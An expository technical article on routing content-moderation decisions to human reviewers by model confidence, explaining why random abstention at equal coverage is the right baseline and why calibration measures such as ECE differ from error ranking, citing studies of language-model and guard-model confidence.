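# Confidence-based versus random abstention: testing whether uncertainty estimates send a model's errors to human review

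## Sending uncertain decisions to people, and why chance is the baseline

Abstention in machine learning means withholding some of a model's decisions and passing those cases to someone else, usually a person. In content moderation, a model decides whether each post breaks the rules, and when it abstains, a human reviewer decides instead. The usual method is to give each decision a confidence score and send the items with the lowest scores to people. This works if the model's mistakes are concentrated among the low scores. To test whether they are, one can compare the results with random abstention, which sends the same number of items to review but picks them at random.

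Choosing which posts people review has become more important as platforms cut reviewers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounted that by November Meta employees were telling the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their old size and that the AI systems often took down posts they should have left up. Meta rejected that description and said that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing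 against violating content, and found 10% more violations. Even if those figures are accurate, the systems still make mistakes, and the remaining reviewers can correct only the ones that reach them.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave general-purpose language models a minimal moderation task in which they read an item and chose option A (flag it as unsafe) or option B (leave it alone). A model can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, as when two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged an item whose writer described coming out to their parents as both the hardest and the most freeing thing they had ever done. The other is a miss, as when OLMo-2-7B let through an item that argued, without using a slur, for barring disabled children from public schools. The two errors do different kinds of damage, and a later section weights them differently.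 Until then, each counts as one wrong decision.

The confidence score then determines whether the model or a person makes the final decision. Moderation pipelines make this choice billions of times a day, according to *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's system, a second, much simpler model estimates the chance that the first one is right. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the first model's decision stands; otherwise, the item goes to a person.

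There are four ways this can turn out:

- The system trusts a right decision, and nobody needs to do anything.
- It trusts a wrong decision, and the error goes live.
- It escalates a wrong decision, and the reviewer has a chance to fix it.
- It escalates a right decision, and the reviewer spends time confirming what the model had already got right.

Any method of picking items, even random selection, will usually send some right and some wrong decisions to reviewers and leave some of each unreviewed. With a good confidence score, reviewers spend more of their time on wrong decisions.

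### Coverage, selective risk and system error

Coverage is the fraction of items the model decides on its own. The review fraction is the remaining share, which goes to people. If 300 posts out of 1,000 go to reviewers, coverage is 70% and the review fraction is 30%.

Two error rates matter here, and people confuse them because both can be called "the error rate after review". Selective risk is the error rate among the items the model decides on its own, so the reviewers' skill doesn't affect it. System error is the error rate over all items, including those the reviewers decide, and it is the rate that users of the platform experience.

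When reviewers are always right, the only errors left are the automated ones, and the two rates have a simple relation:

system error = coverage × selective risk

Real reviewers make mistakes too, which adds a second term and enough trouble to fill a section of its own.

### A thousand posts

Suppose a model decides 1,000 posts and gets 200 of them wrong. The platform can afford 300 reviews, and its reviewers are always right. (An error rate of 20% is on the high side but realistic: on a set of 1,500 multimodal items, Bachar and colleagues saw their language models err on roughly 10 to 20%.)

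If the 300 posts are picked at random, their expected error rate is 20%, the same as in the full set, so reviewers would find 60 errors on average. The other 140 would remain among the 700 unreviewed posts, leaving an error rate of 20% there too. The number found would vary from draw to draw, with about 95% of draws turning up between 49 and 71 errors.

Suppose the platform instead sends the 300 least confident decisions to review, and the reviewers find 120 errors. That leaves 80 errors among the 700 unreviewed decisions, or 11.4%. The best possible ordering would send every wrong decision to review before any correct one, so the 300 reviewed decisions would include all 200 errors and 100 correct decisions.

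A bad score might tend to give wrong decisions higher confidence than right ones, and so send only 40 errors to human review.

| How the 300 posts are chosen | Errors found | Errors left | Selective risk | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 200 in 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Lottery | 60 | 140 in 700 | 20% | 14% |
| Confidence | 120 | 80 in 700 | 11.4% | 8% |
| Perfect ordering | 200 | 0 in 700 | 0% | 0% |
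| Backward score | 40 | 160 in 700 | 22.9% | 16% |

The lottery cuts the system error from 20% to 14% without any information about which decisions are wrong. The improvement comes entirely from the reviewers, who fix the mistakes that happen to be among the 300 posts they check. Selective risk stays the same, because the error rate among the 700 unreviewed posts is no lower than it was among the original 1,000.

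Even with the backward score, a platform would see its errors fall by a fifth, from 200 to 160, and might well announce that confidence-based review works. Sending the same number of decisions to review at random would have removed more errors. A fall in system error after a review queue opens is good for users, but on its own it is no evidence that the confidence score separates wrong decisions from right ones.

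System error is the right measure for judging the whole operation. It can also be used instead of selective risk to judge the score, as long as the comparison is with a random selection of the same size. Here that means comparing 8% with 14%, not with the 20% error rate before any review. Of the 12-point fall from 20% to 8%, six points would have come from reviewing 300 posts at random, and ordering posts by the score accounts for the other six. Random selection would need 600 reviews to bring the system error down to 8%, so in this example the score saves 300 reviews for every 1,000 posts.

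### The same trap without reviewers

A similar problem arises with language models that answer questions, where abstaining means declining to answer and no person steps in. A common measure is the hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random lowers this rate without improving any decision. As with the thousand posts, if a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and then declines 300 at random, its hallucination rate drops from 20% to 14%, but it also withholds about 240 correct answers.

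They add an example of how a single score can mislead when two models abstain at different rates. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate, 0.05% against 8%, but the second correctly answers 72% of all questions, against 4.95% for the first. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. For the same reason, the lottery in the moderation test has to select as many items as the confidence-based queue.

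Fixing the coverage also makes it easy to see exactly what a score must do to beat chance. Write e for the model's error rate before any review, q for the review fraction, and p for the share of reviewed items on which the model was wrong (the review efficiency). Then

selective risk = (e − q × p) / (1 − q)

The numerator represents the errors that remain after review, and the denominator represents the items that remain. For a model whose answers stay fixed, Zhang and colleagues' decomposition of risk reduces to the same formula. With the confidence score above, e is 0.2, q is 0.3 and p is 120/300, or 0.4, which gives 0.08/0.7, the 11.4% in the table. With a lottery, p equals e on average, so the (1 − q) cancels and selective risk is e. Selective risk falls below e only when p is greater than e, which means the automated decisions improve only if the model is wrong more often on the posts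 sent to review than on posts in general. The backward score fails this condition because the model is wrong on 40 of the 300 posts it sends to review, or 13%, compared with 20% overall.

Sending the right *number* of items to review does not satisfy the condition either, because they can still be the wrong items. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They trained one version of the model Qwen3-4B on worked rationales from a stronger model. It chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, by the study's criterion. It therefore delegated roughly the right number, but its individual choices were right only 79.0% of the time, and choosing at random at the same rate would have been right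 about 71% of the time. Another version, trained by rewarding correct choices, was right 87.8% of the time.

### Where the reject option came from

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide is older than most of machine learning. Chow, whose 1957 paper is reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn or smudged print made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Chow worked out which rule makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. The comparison with random abstention also holds the number of rejected items fixed.

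In a second paper, Chow (1970) stated the rule more simply. The machine computes the probability of each possible character given the scan, and rejects the pattern if the largest probability falls below a threshold. Rejected patterns are rescanned or inspected by hand. Chow warned that errors seldom fall by one for each rejection, because the machine would have read some of the rejected patterns correctly. In the thousand-post example, a perfect ordering would remove one error per review until no errors remained. Ordering by confidence score removes 0.4 errors per review, and the lottery removes 0.2.

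The error rate in Chow's papers is a share of all patterns, including the rejected ones. It therefore behaves like the error rate of a system with flawless inspectors, and even random rejection would lower it. Chow's own comparison is still valid because it was between rules with equal rejection rates. But a reader who takes a falling curve of this kind as proof of a good rejection rule is making the mistake described above.

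The modern definitions divide by the accepted items only. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, noted that Chow's solutions assumed full knowledge of the underlying probabilities, and set out to study what a machine can achieve when it has to learn from examples. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, makes the decision. The second, g, gives the probability of accepting that decision for each input x, so the classifier rejects x with probability 1 − g(x). Coverage is the average of g, and

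risk = average of (loss × g) / average of g

where the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Because g can be a probability, the lottery is a legitimate selective classifier in this scheme. It is the one with g(x) = 0.7 for every post. The 0.7 comes out of the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, leaving the plain error rate. Hu uses this fact for the baseline in *Safety-Flag*: under random abstention, the expected selective risk is the model's full error rate, at any coverage.

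Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks that were already trained. They attached a confidence score to a network's outputs and searched for a threshold that would keep the selective risk under a chosen limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while still deciding almost 60% of the test images. An answer there counted as wrong only if the true label was missing from the network's five best guesses. They argued that, for choosing what to reject, the ideal score only has to put the decisions in the right order, so it need not be a probability.

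## Where confidence scores come from, and why calibration is not enough

If a confidence score only has to rank decisions by how likely they are to be correct, almost any number attached to a decision can serve as one. A platform can get a score in six common ways: read the model's output probabilities, compute their entropy, prompt the model to state its confidence, repeat the same decision several times and measure agreement, compare several separately trained models, or train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. These scores differ in cost, in the access they need to the model, and in how finely they distinguish between posts.

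### Output probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token it could write next. In the two-option moderation task, Hu fixed the start of the reply so that the next token would be the letter A or B, took the logits of those two letters, and converted them into probabilities that add up to one:

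P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

The model picks the option with the higher probability, and that probability is the confidence score. If the logits are 3 for A and 1 for B, the model flags the post with a confidence of 88%. Guard models, language models trained specifically for moderation, usually use "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no" instead of letters.

This score takes a single run and almost no extra computation, but it requires the token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. For that reason, Hu could not compute it for gpt-5.4-mini.

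How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of each answer in different contexts. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The average AUROC was 0.568 when only the bare question came before the answer, and 0.757 when the prompt that had originally produced the answer came before it. The answers were identical, and most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. A platform should therefore read the probability under the same prompt that produces the decision.

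Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For two options, with p the probability of one of them, it is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

When a model chooses between two options, entropy is highest when p, the probability of one option, is 0.5, and falls steadily as p moves towards 0 or 1. A decision made with 70% confidence has an entropy of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and one made with 90% has 0.33. Sending the posts with the highest entropy to review therefore selects the same posts as sending those whose chosen option has the lowest probability. Ranking posts by the margin, the gap between the two probabilities, also gives the same order, with the smallest margins reviewed first.

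With three or more options, top probability and entropy can disagree about which post is more uncertain. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost zero to three policy categories for one post, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The second post has the higher top probability but also the higher entropy (0.95 against 0.69), so the first post goes to review first if posts are ranked by top probability, and the second does if they are ranked by entropy.

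### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence requires only the model's text, so it works with any service. Hu prompted the model for a number from 1 to 10 alongside its decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a separate request, sent after the model has answered, for a whole number from 0 to 100, with explanations of what 0, 70 and 100 mean. One reason for caution, as the title indicates, is that a model can be strongly committed to a wrong answer.

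It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a score given before the model starts reasoning can only estimate whether it will solve this kind of problem, while a score given after the answer can also reflect that particular answer. The later score is more relevant for a review queue, since the reviewer needs to know whether this decision is wrong.

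### Repeated answers, several models and a second model

Another approach is to run the model several times with some randomness in its choice of words and count how often it gives the same decision. If four answers out of five are "flag", the confidence is 80%. Like stated confidence, this needs only the output text, but five answers take about five times as much computation as one.

When the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, repeating the question adds little. Under ordinary sampling, the share of runs that choose A settles towards P(A), so the platform pays for repeated runs to estimate a number it could get exactly from the logits. Repetition is more useful when the model reasons first, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. Even then, a model that makes the same mistake in every run will get the maximum agreement score.

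Another kind of disagreement is between separately trained models. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the usual method, which trains several copies from different random starting points, and a variant that combines versions saved during a single training run. The system can average the copies' probabilities to make the decision and use their variance to measure doubt. Suppose three copies put the probability of "flag" at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 for one post, and at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.12 for another. Both averages are 0.70, but only the second post has any variance. Training several large models takes a lot of computing power, and copies that learned from the same mislabelled examples may agree on the same error.

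The last option is to train a second model on past decisions, labelled right or wrong, to predict the chance that a new decision is wrong. Its inputs can be the simpler scores, as in the system of Bachar and colleagues, or the first model's activations, which are the numbers that model computes between input and output. Using activations requires access to the first model's weights.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tested such a predictor on nine language models and five sets of four-option questions. They measured how each model's internal state changed from layer to layer, combined those measurements with the option probability, and trained a simple classifier to predict errors. The predictor's average selective risk over all coverages was lower than that of the option probability alone in 41 of the 45 combinations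 of model and question set. The improvement was almost 22 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B on the same test. Each predictor was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so a platform will probably need new labels when its content changes.

### Stated confidence against token probability

Stated confidence and token probability require the least computation of any confidence scores, and researchers have compared them many times with conflicting results. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and found that a score based on the answer's first token beat both stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*,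 got a different ranking when they averaged Qwen3-32B's results over four text-classification datasets.

| Comparison (average AUROC) | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The First Token Knows* | 0.820 | 0.700 | 0.793 |
| Kim and Kang, bare question | 0.568 | 0.702 | not tested |
| Kim and Kang, original prompt | 0.757 | 0.702 | not tested |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.573 |

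The rows use different models and questions, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Where the researcher reads the token probability explains at least part of the conflict, since Kim and Kang's two rows show that this choice can change which score does better on the same answers. On moderation decisions, Hu found that token probability did better for all six general-purpose models, as a later section discusses.

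Reasoning complicates the choice further. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. They also interrupted the reasoning after each token to check what the verdict would have been at that point. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. This is probably because the reasoning already supports a verdict by the end, so the probability of the final word mostly reflects whether it matches that reasoning. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect in three reasoning models, whose top option almost always had a probability close to 1 when thinking was on.

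Stated confidence seems to benefit from reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 pairings, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence the paper used. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning improved stated confidence but worsened token probability in one model, QwQ-32B. They measured how much unsafe content it caught when at most 1% of safe content could be flagged. With reasoning switched on, the share caught using token probability fell from 30.6% to 16.8%, while the share caught using stated confidence rose from 10.0% to 15.5%. (This measures how well a score separates unsafe content from safe content, which is related to, but not the same as, how well it separates wrong decisions from right ones.) Token probability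 without reasoning was still the best of the four by a wide margin, but reasoning tended to make the decisions more accurate, so a platform may want to take the decision from a run with reasoning and the score from a run without it.

### Ties

A score can rank one post above another only if they get different numbers. A whole-number scale from 1 to 10 sorts posts into at most ten groups. Agreement among five answers to a two-option question sorts them into at most three, because the majority can only be three, four or five answers.

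In the previous section's example, the model made 200 wrong decisions on 1,000 posts, and there was room for 300 reviews. Suppose the model gives 850 posts a score of 9 and the other 150 lower scores, and that 60 of the errors are in the lower group. The first 150 reviews find those 60 errors. The other 150 reviews have to come from the 850 posts marked 9, which contain 140 errors. These posts all have the same score, so the score can't be used to choose among them, and a random draw finds about 25 more errors. The total of 85 is better than the 60 that choosing all 300 posts at random would find, but half of the reviewed posts are still chosen at random.

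How the software breaks ties also matters. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, so if a test file lists the hardest posts first, the score will look better than it is. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

Real models give many answers the same confidence score, even when the scale allows finer distinctions. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative and to give its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight different scores, and more than half were exactly 95. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

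Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on only 79% of those. The scores still had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so a few coarse groups can still carry a good deal of information.

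Dai and Wang tested several confidence scales, judging each by how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model. The improvement over 0 to 100 was small for GPT-5.2 (from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 means the ratings use all the available information) and larger for LLaMA-4-Maverick (from 0.82 to 0.89). A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the ratings out, because the models still gave numbers near the top. These tests covered exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions, so a moderation team would need to repeat them on its own posts.

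When token probabilities are available, there is a neater fix. A model that writes "95" also assigned some probability to other digits in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over those possibilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, it contributes 3.5, for a total of 91.5. On SST-2, this weighting increased the number of distinct scores from eight to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%.

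Ties can also distort published comparisons. One common measure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement among four answers ranked first of five methods when Merdjanovska and colleagues joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected, so a straight line rises towards 100% across the whole group of answers tied for highest confidence. But rejecting tied answers at random leaves their expected accuracy unchanged, so the straight line raises the method's score for an improvement that nobody could obtain.

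### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is not what a review queue needs most, as two imaginary models show. Both decide 1,000 posts and get 200 wrong.

The flat model gives every post a confidence of 80%. It is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help in choosing which posts to review, because they are all the same. Its queue of 300 posts is therefore chosen at random and contains 60 errors on average.

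The overconfident model assigns 99% confidence to every correct decision and 98% to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since the decisions marked 98% are never right. But all 200 errors rank below all 800 correct decisions, so a review queue of the 300 least confident decisions includes every error.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. The usual method sorts the decisions into groups (bins) by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

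ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total number of decisions, acc_b is the share of decisions in the bin that are right, and conf_b is the average confidence in the bin. The flat model's decisions all fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. The overconfident model's decisions all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where average confidence is 0.988 and accuracy is 0.8, so its ECE is 0.188. The flat model therefore has the better ECE, even though its scores are useless for finding errors and the overconfident model's scores rank every right decision above every wrong one.

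The choice of bins also affects ECE. If the 98% and 99% decisions had separate bins, the overconfident model's ECE would be 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.204. With unlimited data, grouping different confidences together can lower the ECE but never raise it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) restates this known result.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a model that is right half the time. A score that is always 0.5 has an ECE of 0. A score that gives 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones separates them completely, yet its ECE is 0.25.

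Less extreme versions occur in practice. On trivia questions, Yoon and colleagues found that a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, about a third of its non-reasoning counterpart's 0.129, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 against 0.769. In moderation, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a case where the confidence scores of a model named Laya had a competitive Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) but were poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

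Calibration still matters for other purposes. If a platform wants to automate only decisions with at least a 95% chance of being right, its confidence scores must match the actual probabilities. They don't have to match when the platform has capacity for 300 reviews and just needs to pick the 300 decisions with the lowest scores.

### Why one temperature leaves the queue unchanged

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfident models. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities. Engineers choose T using a set of labelled examples, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows when the model gives the true label a low probability. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 has the opposite effect.

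For a two-option decision, let d be the logit of the chosen option minus the logit of the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by the chosen option's term gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Whatever the value of T, the post with the larger d has the higher confidence. With d equal to 4 and 2, the confidences are 98% and 88% at T = 1, and 73% and 62% at T = 4. The post with d = 2 goes to review first in both cases. The model's decision on each post also stays the same, because dividing both logits by a positive number doesn't change which is larger.

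So a platform could cut its ECE sharply and still send exactly the same posts to its reviewers. For each of Hu's general-purpose models, a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing the order of the confidence scores. The same argument applies to stated confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how to convert a stated probability back into a logit and apply a temperature to it, and reports that the ranking, and therefore the risk-coverage curve, stayed the same.

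Rounding is a small practical exception. If a system stores confidence to two decimal places, 0.998 and 0.996 both become 1.00 and their order is lost. At T = 4 they would be stored as 0.83 and 0.80, which preserves their order even though the temperature adds no information. Sorting by d itself avoids the problem.

### When recalibration does change the order

Other repairs can change the order of posts in the queue. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original score rises. Suppose decisions scored 0.90 were right 85% of the time in the labelled sample, and those scored 0.92 only 80% of the time. Isotonic regression gives both groups the same value, so posts that used to be ranked one above the other are now tied, but it never reverses their order.

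Histogram binning replaces each decision's confidence score with the observed accuracy of its bin, which creates ties within bins and can reverse the order between them. A reversal improves the ranking if the higher-confidence bin really is less accurate, but worsens it if that bin only appears less accurate because the sample was small. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that histogram binning gave the best ECE of the methods it compared, but lowered AUROC in most cases.

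Even a single temperature can reorder posts when there are several options. Suppose the probabilities for one post are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and for another 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. At T = 1 the first has the higher confidence, 60% against 55%. At T = 2 the order flips, with 46% for the first and 49% for the second. Raising the temperature moves probability to the less likely options, and the first post's confidence falls further because two of its other options have substantial probability, while the second post has only one. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this effect by choosing the temperature that gives the best ordering on labelled data, instead of the best probabilities.

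Fitting separate temperatures to separate groups has a similar effect. For example, a moderation model might be well calibrated in English but overconfident in another language, where it needs a temperature of 4. An English post with a confidence of 80% stays at 80%, while a post in the other language falls from 90% to 63% and goes to review first. The order of posts within each language doesn't change. The queue improves because the adjusted scores reflect that the model is right less often at 90% confidence in the other language than in English.

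The groups can also come from a second model. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes one such method, Selective Scaling, for labelling the pixels of an image. A small network is trained to predict which labels are right, then one temperature is fitted to those labels and another to the rest. The method's value for ordering depends on how well the network detects errors.

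Rabanser and Papernot conclude that rescaling a score does little to bring a classifier closer to the perfect ordering. The calibration methods that improved the ordering in their experiments used additional information about each input.

### Calibration in nine guard models

The largest study of calibration in moderation models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), predates most of this work. It tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. All nine could judge a chatbot's responses, and six could also judge users' messages to it. For each verdict, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two label words to add up to one. They then used these probabilities to compute ECE.

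Every guard was poorly calibrated on average. For users' messages, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier based on Llama 2. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence of 90% or more. The study also reports F1, a measure of classification accuracy, but neither F1 nor ECE measures whether wrong verdicts have lower confidence than right ones. These results therefore can't show which guard's confidence scores would be best for choosing verdicts to review.

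The averages combine very different results across datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on one set of messages and 68.1% on another. On messages designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. ECE also varied with the source of the text. A classifier based on Mistral had an ECE of 3.0% on one chatbot's responses and 30.1% on another's.

This variation makes recalibration harder. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on a single benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to every benchmark. For Llama Guard, ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but average ECE over all the message benchmarks fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. On responses, the temperature improved average calibration for eight of the nine guards and worsened it for MD-Judge. Hu's much larger reductions came from fitting and testing on different halves of the same pool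 of items. A temperature that improves calibration on last month's posts may improve it much less on a new kind of post.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It measures a guard's bias towards one label when the input is empty, then corrects for it. When the user's message was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. With two labels, the correction amounts to adding a constant to the difference between the logits of "safe" and "unsafe". If the bias is towards "safe", this lowers confidence in "safe" verdicts, raises it in "unsafe" ones, and changes the closest "safe" verdicts to "unsafe". Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can therefore change both which posts go to review and the model's verdicts on them. On users' messages, it lowered average ECE for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4%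 to 24.1%.

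## Measuring how well confidence ranks errors

To test whether a model's mistakes have lower confidence than its correct decisions, one can sort decisions with known correct answers by confidence and see where the errors fall. The measures below all use only this order, but they differ in how much weight they give errors at each rank, so the choice of measure can change which confidence score looks best.

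### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model makes ten decisions and gets three wrong. If we rank the decisions from most to least confident, the errors are in third, eighth and tenth place. We can then calculate the selective risk from automating only the most confident decision, then the top two, and so on.

| Decisions automated | Newest decision | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ordering |
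|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | right | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 | right | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve rises with each error and falls with each correct decision. At full coverage, nothing goes to review, so the curve ends at the model's overall error rate, here 30%.

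Averaged over many random orderings, random abstention gives a flat line at 30%. With perfect ordering, the curve stays at zero until the model has automated all seven correct decisions, then rises to 30%. A useful score gives a curve between these two, but a curve can cross the random line, as this one does at 30% coverage.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plotted this curve in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* for a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-100 into 100 categories. The network misclassified about 29% of all the images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence scores.

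Researchers handle tied scores in different ways. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the selective risk expected if tied decisions are ordered randomly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in their original order when it computes one of its measures.

### Measures for a queue of fixed size

A platform that knows how many reviews it can afford needs only one point on the curve. There are three common ways to describe that point. With e for the model's error rate, q for the review fraction and p for review efficiency, as before, the thousand posts with 200 errors and 300 reviews give these values:

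| Measure | Formula | Random | Confidence | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | (e − qp) / (1 − q) | 20% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Error capture rate | qp / e | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Review efficiency | p | 20% | 40% | 66.7% |

Under random review, selective risk and review efficiency both equal the error rate e on average, and the capture rate equals the review fraction q. Under a perfect ranking, the values depend on whether the queue has room for every error. If it does, selective risk is 0, capture is 100% and efficiency is e/q. If it doesn't, every reviewed item is an error, so efficiency is 100%, capture is q/e and selective risk is (e − q)/(1 − q).

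Each measure is incomplete. The score with the lowest selective risk at 70% coverage might not have the lowest at 90%, which is one reason *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The error capture rate rises with the size of the queue even when the score is useless, and reaches 100% when people review everything. Review efficiency doesn't account for errors outside the queue. If a queue contains ten posts, all wrongly decided, its efficiency is 100%, but 190 of the 200 errors go unreviewed.

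Review efficiency also tends to be higher for worse models, because they have more errors to find. Suppose a platform reviews 10% of posts. A model with a 5% error rate can't exceed 50% efficiency, even with perfect ordering, while a model with a 20% error rate could reach 100%.

### How review efficiency determines system accuracy

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, derived a simple link between review efficiency and the accuracy of the whole system. They assumed that reviewers are always right. The final decision on a post is then correct in two cases: the model was right, or the model was wrong and the post went to review. The two cases can't both happen, so their probabilities add up:

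system accuracy = P(model right) + P(model wrong and post reviewed)

The last term is the chance that a post goes to review, multiplied by the chance that the model was wrong on a reviewed post. Those are the review fraction and the review efficiency, so

system accuracy = model accuracy + review fraction × review efficiency

For the thousand posts, the model's accuracy is 0.8 and the review fraction is 0.3:

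- Confidence: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.92
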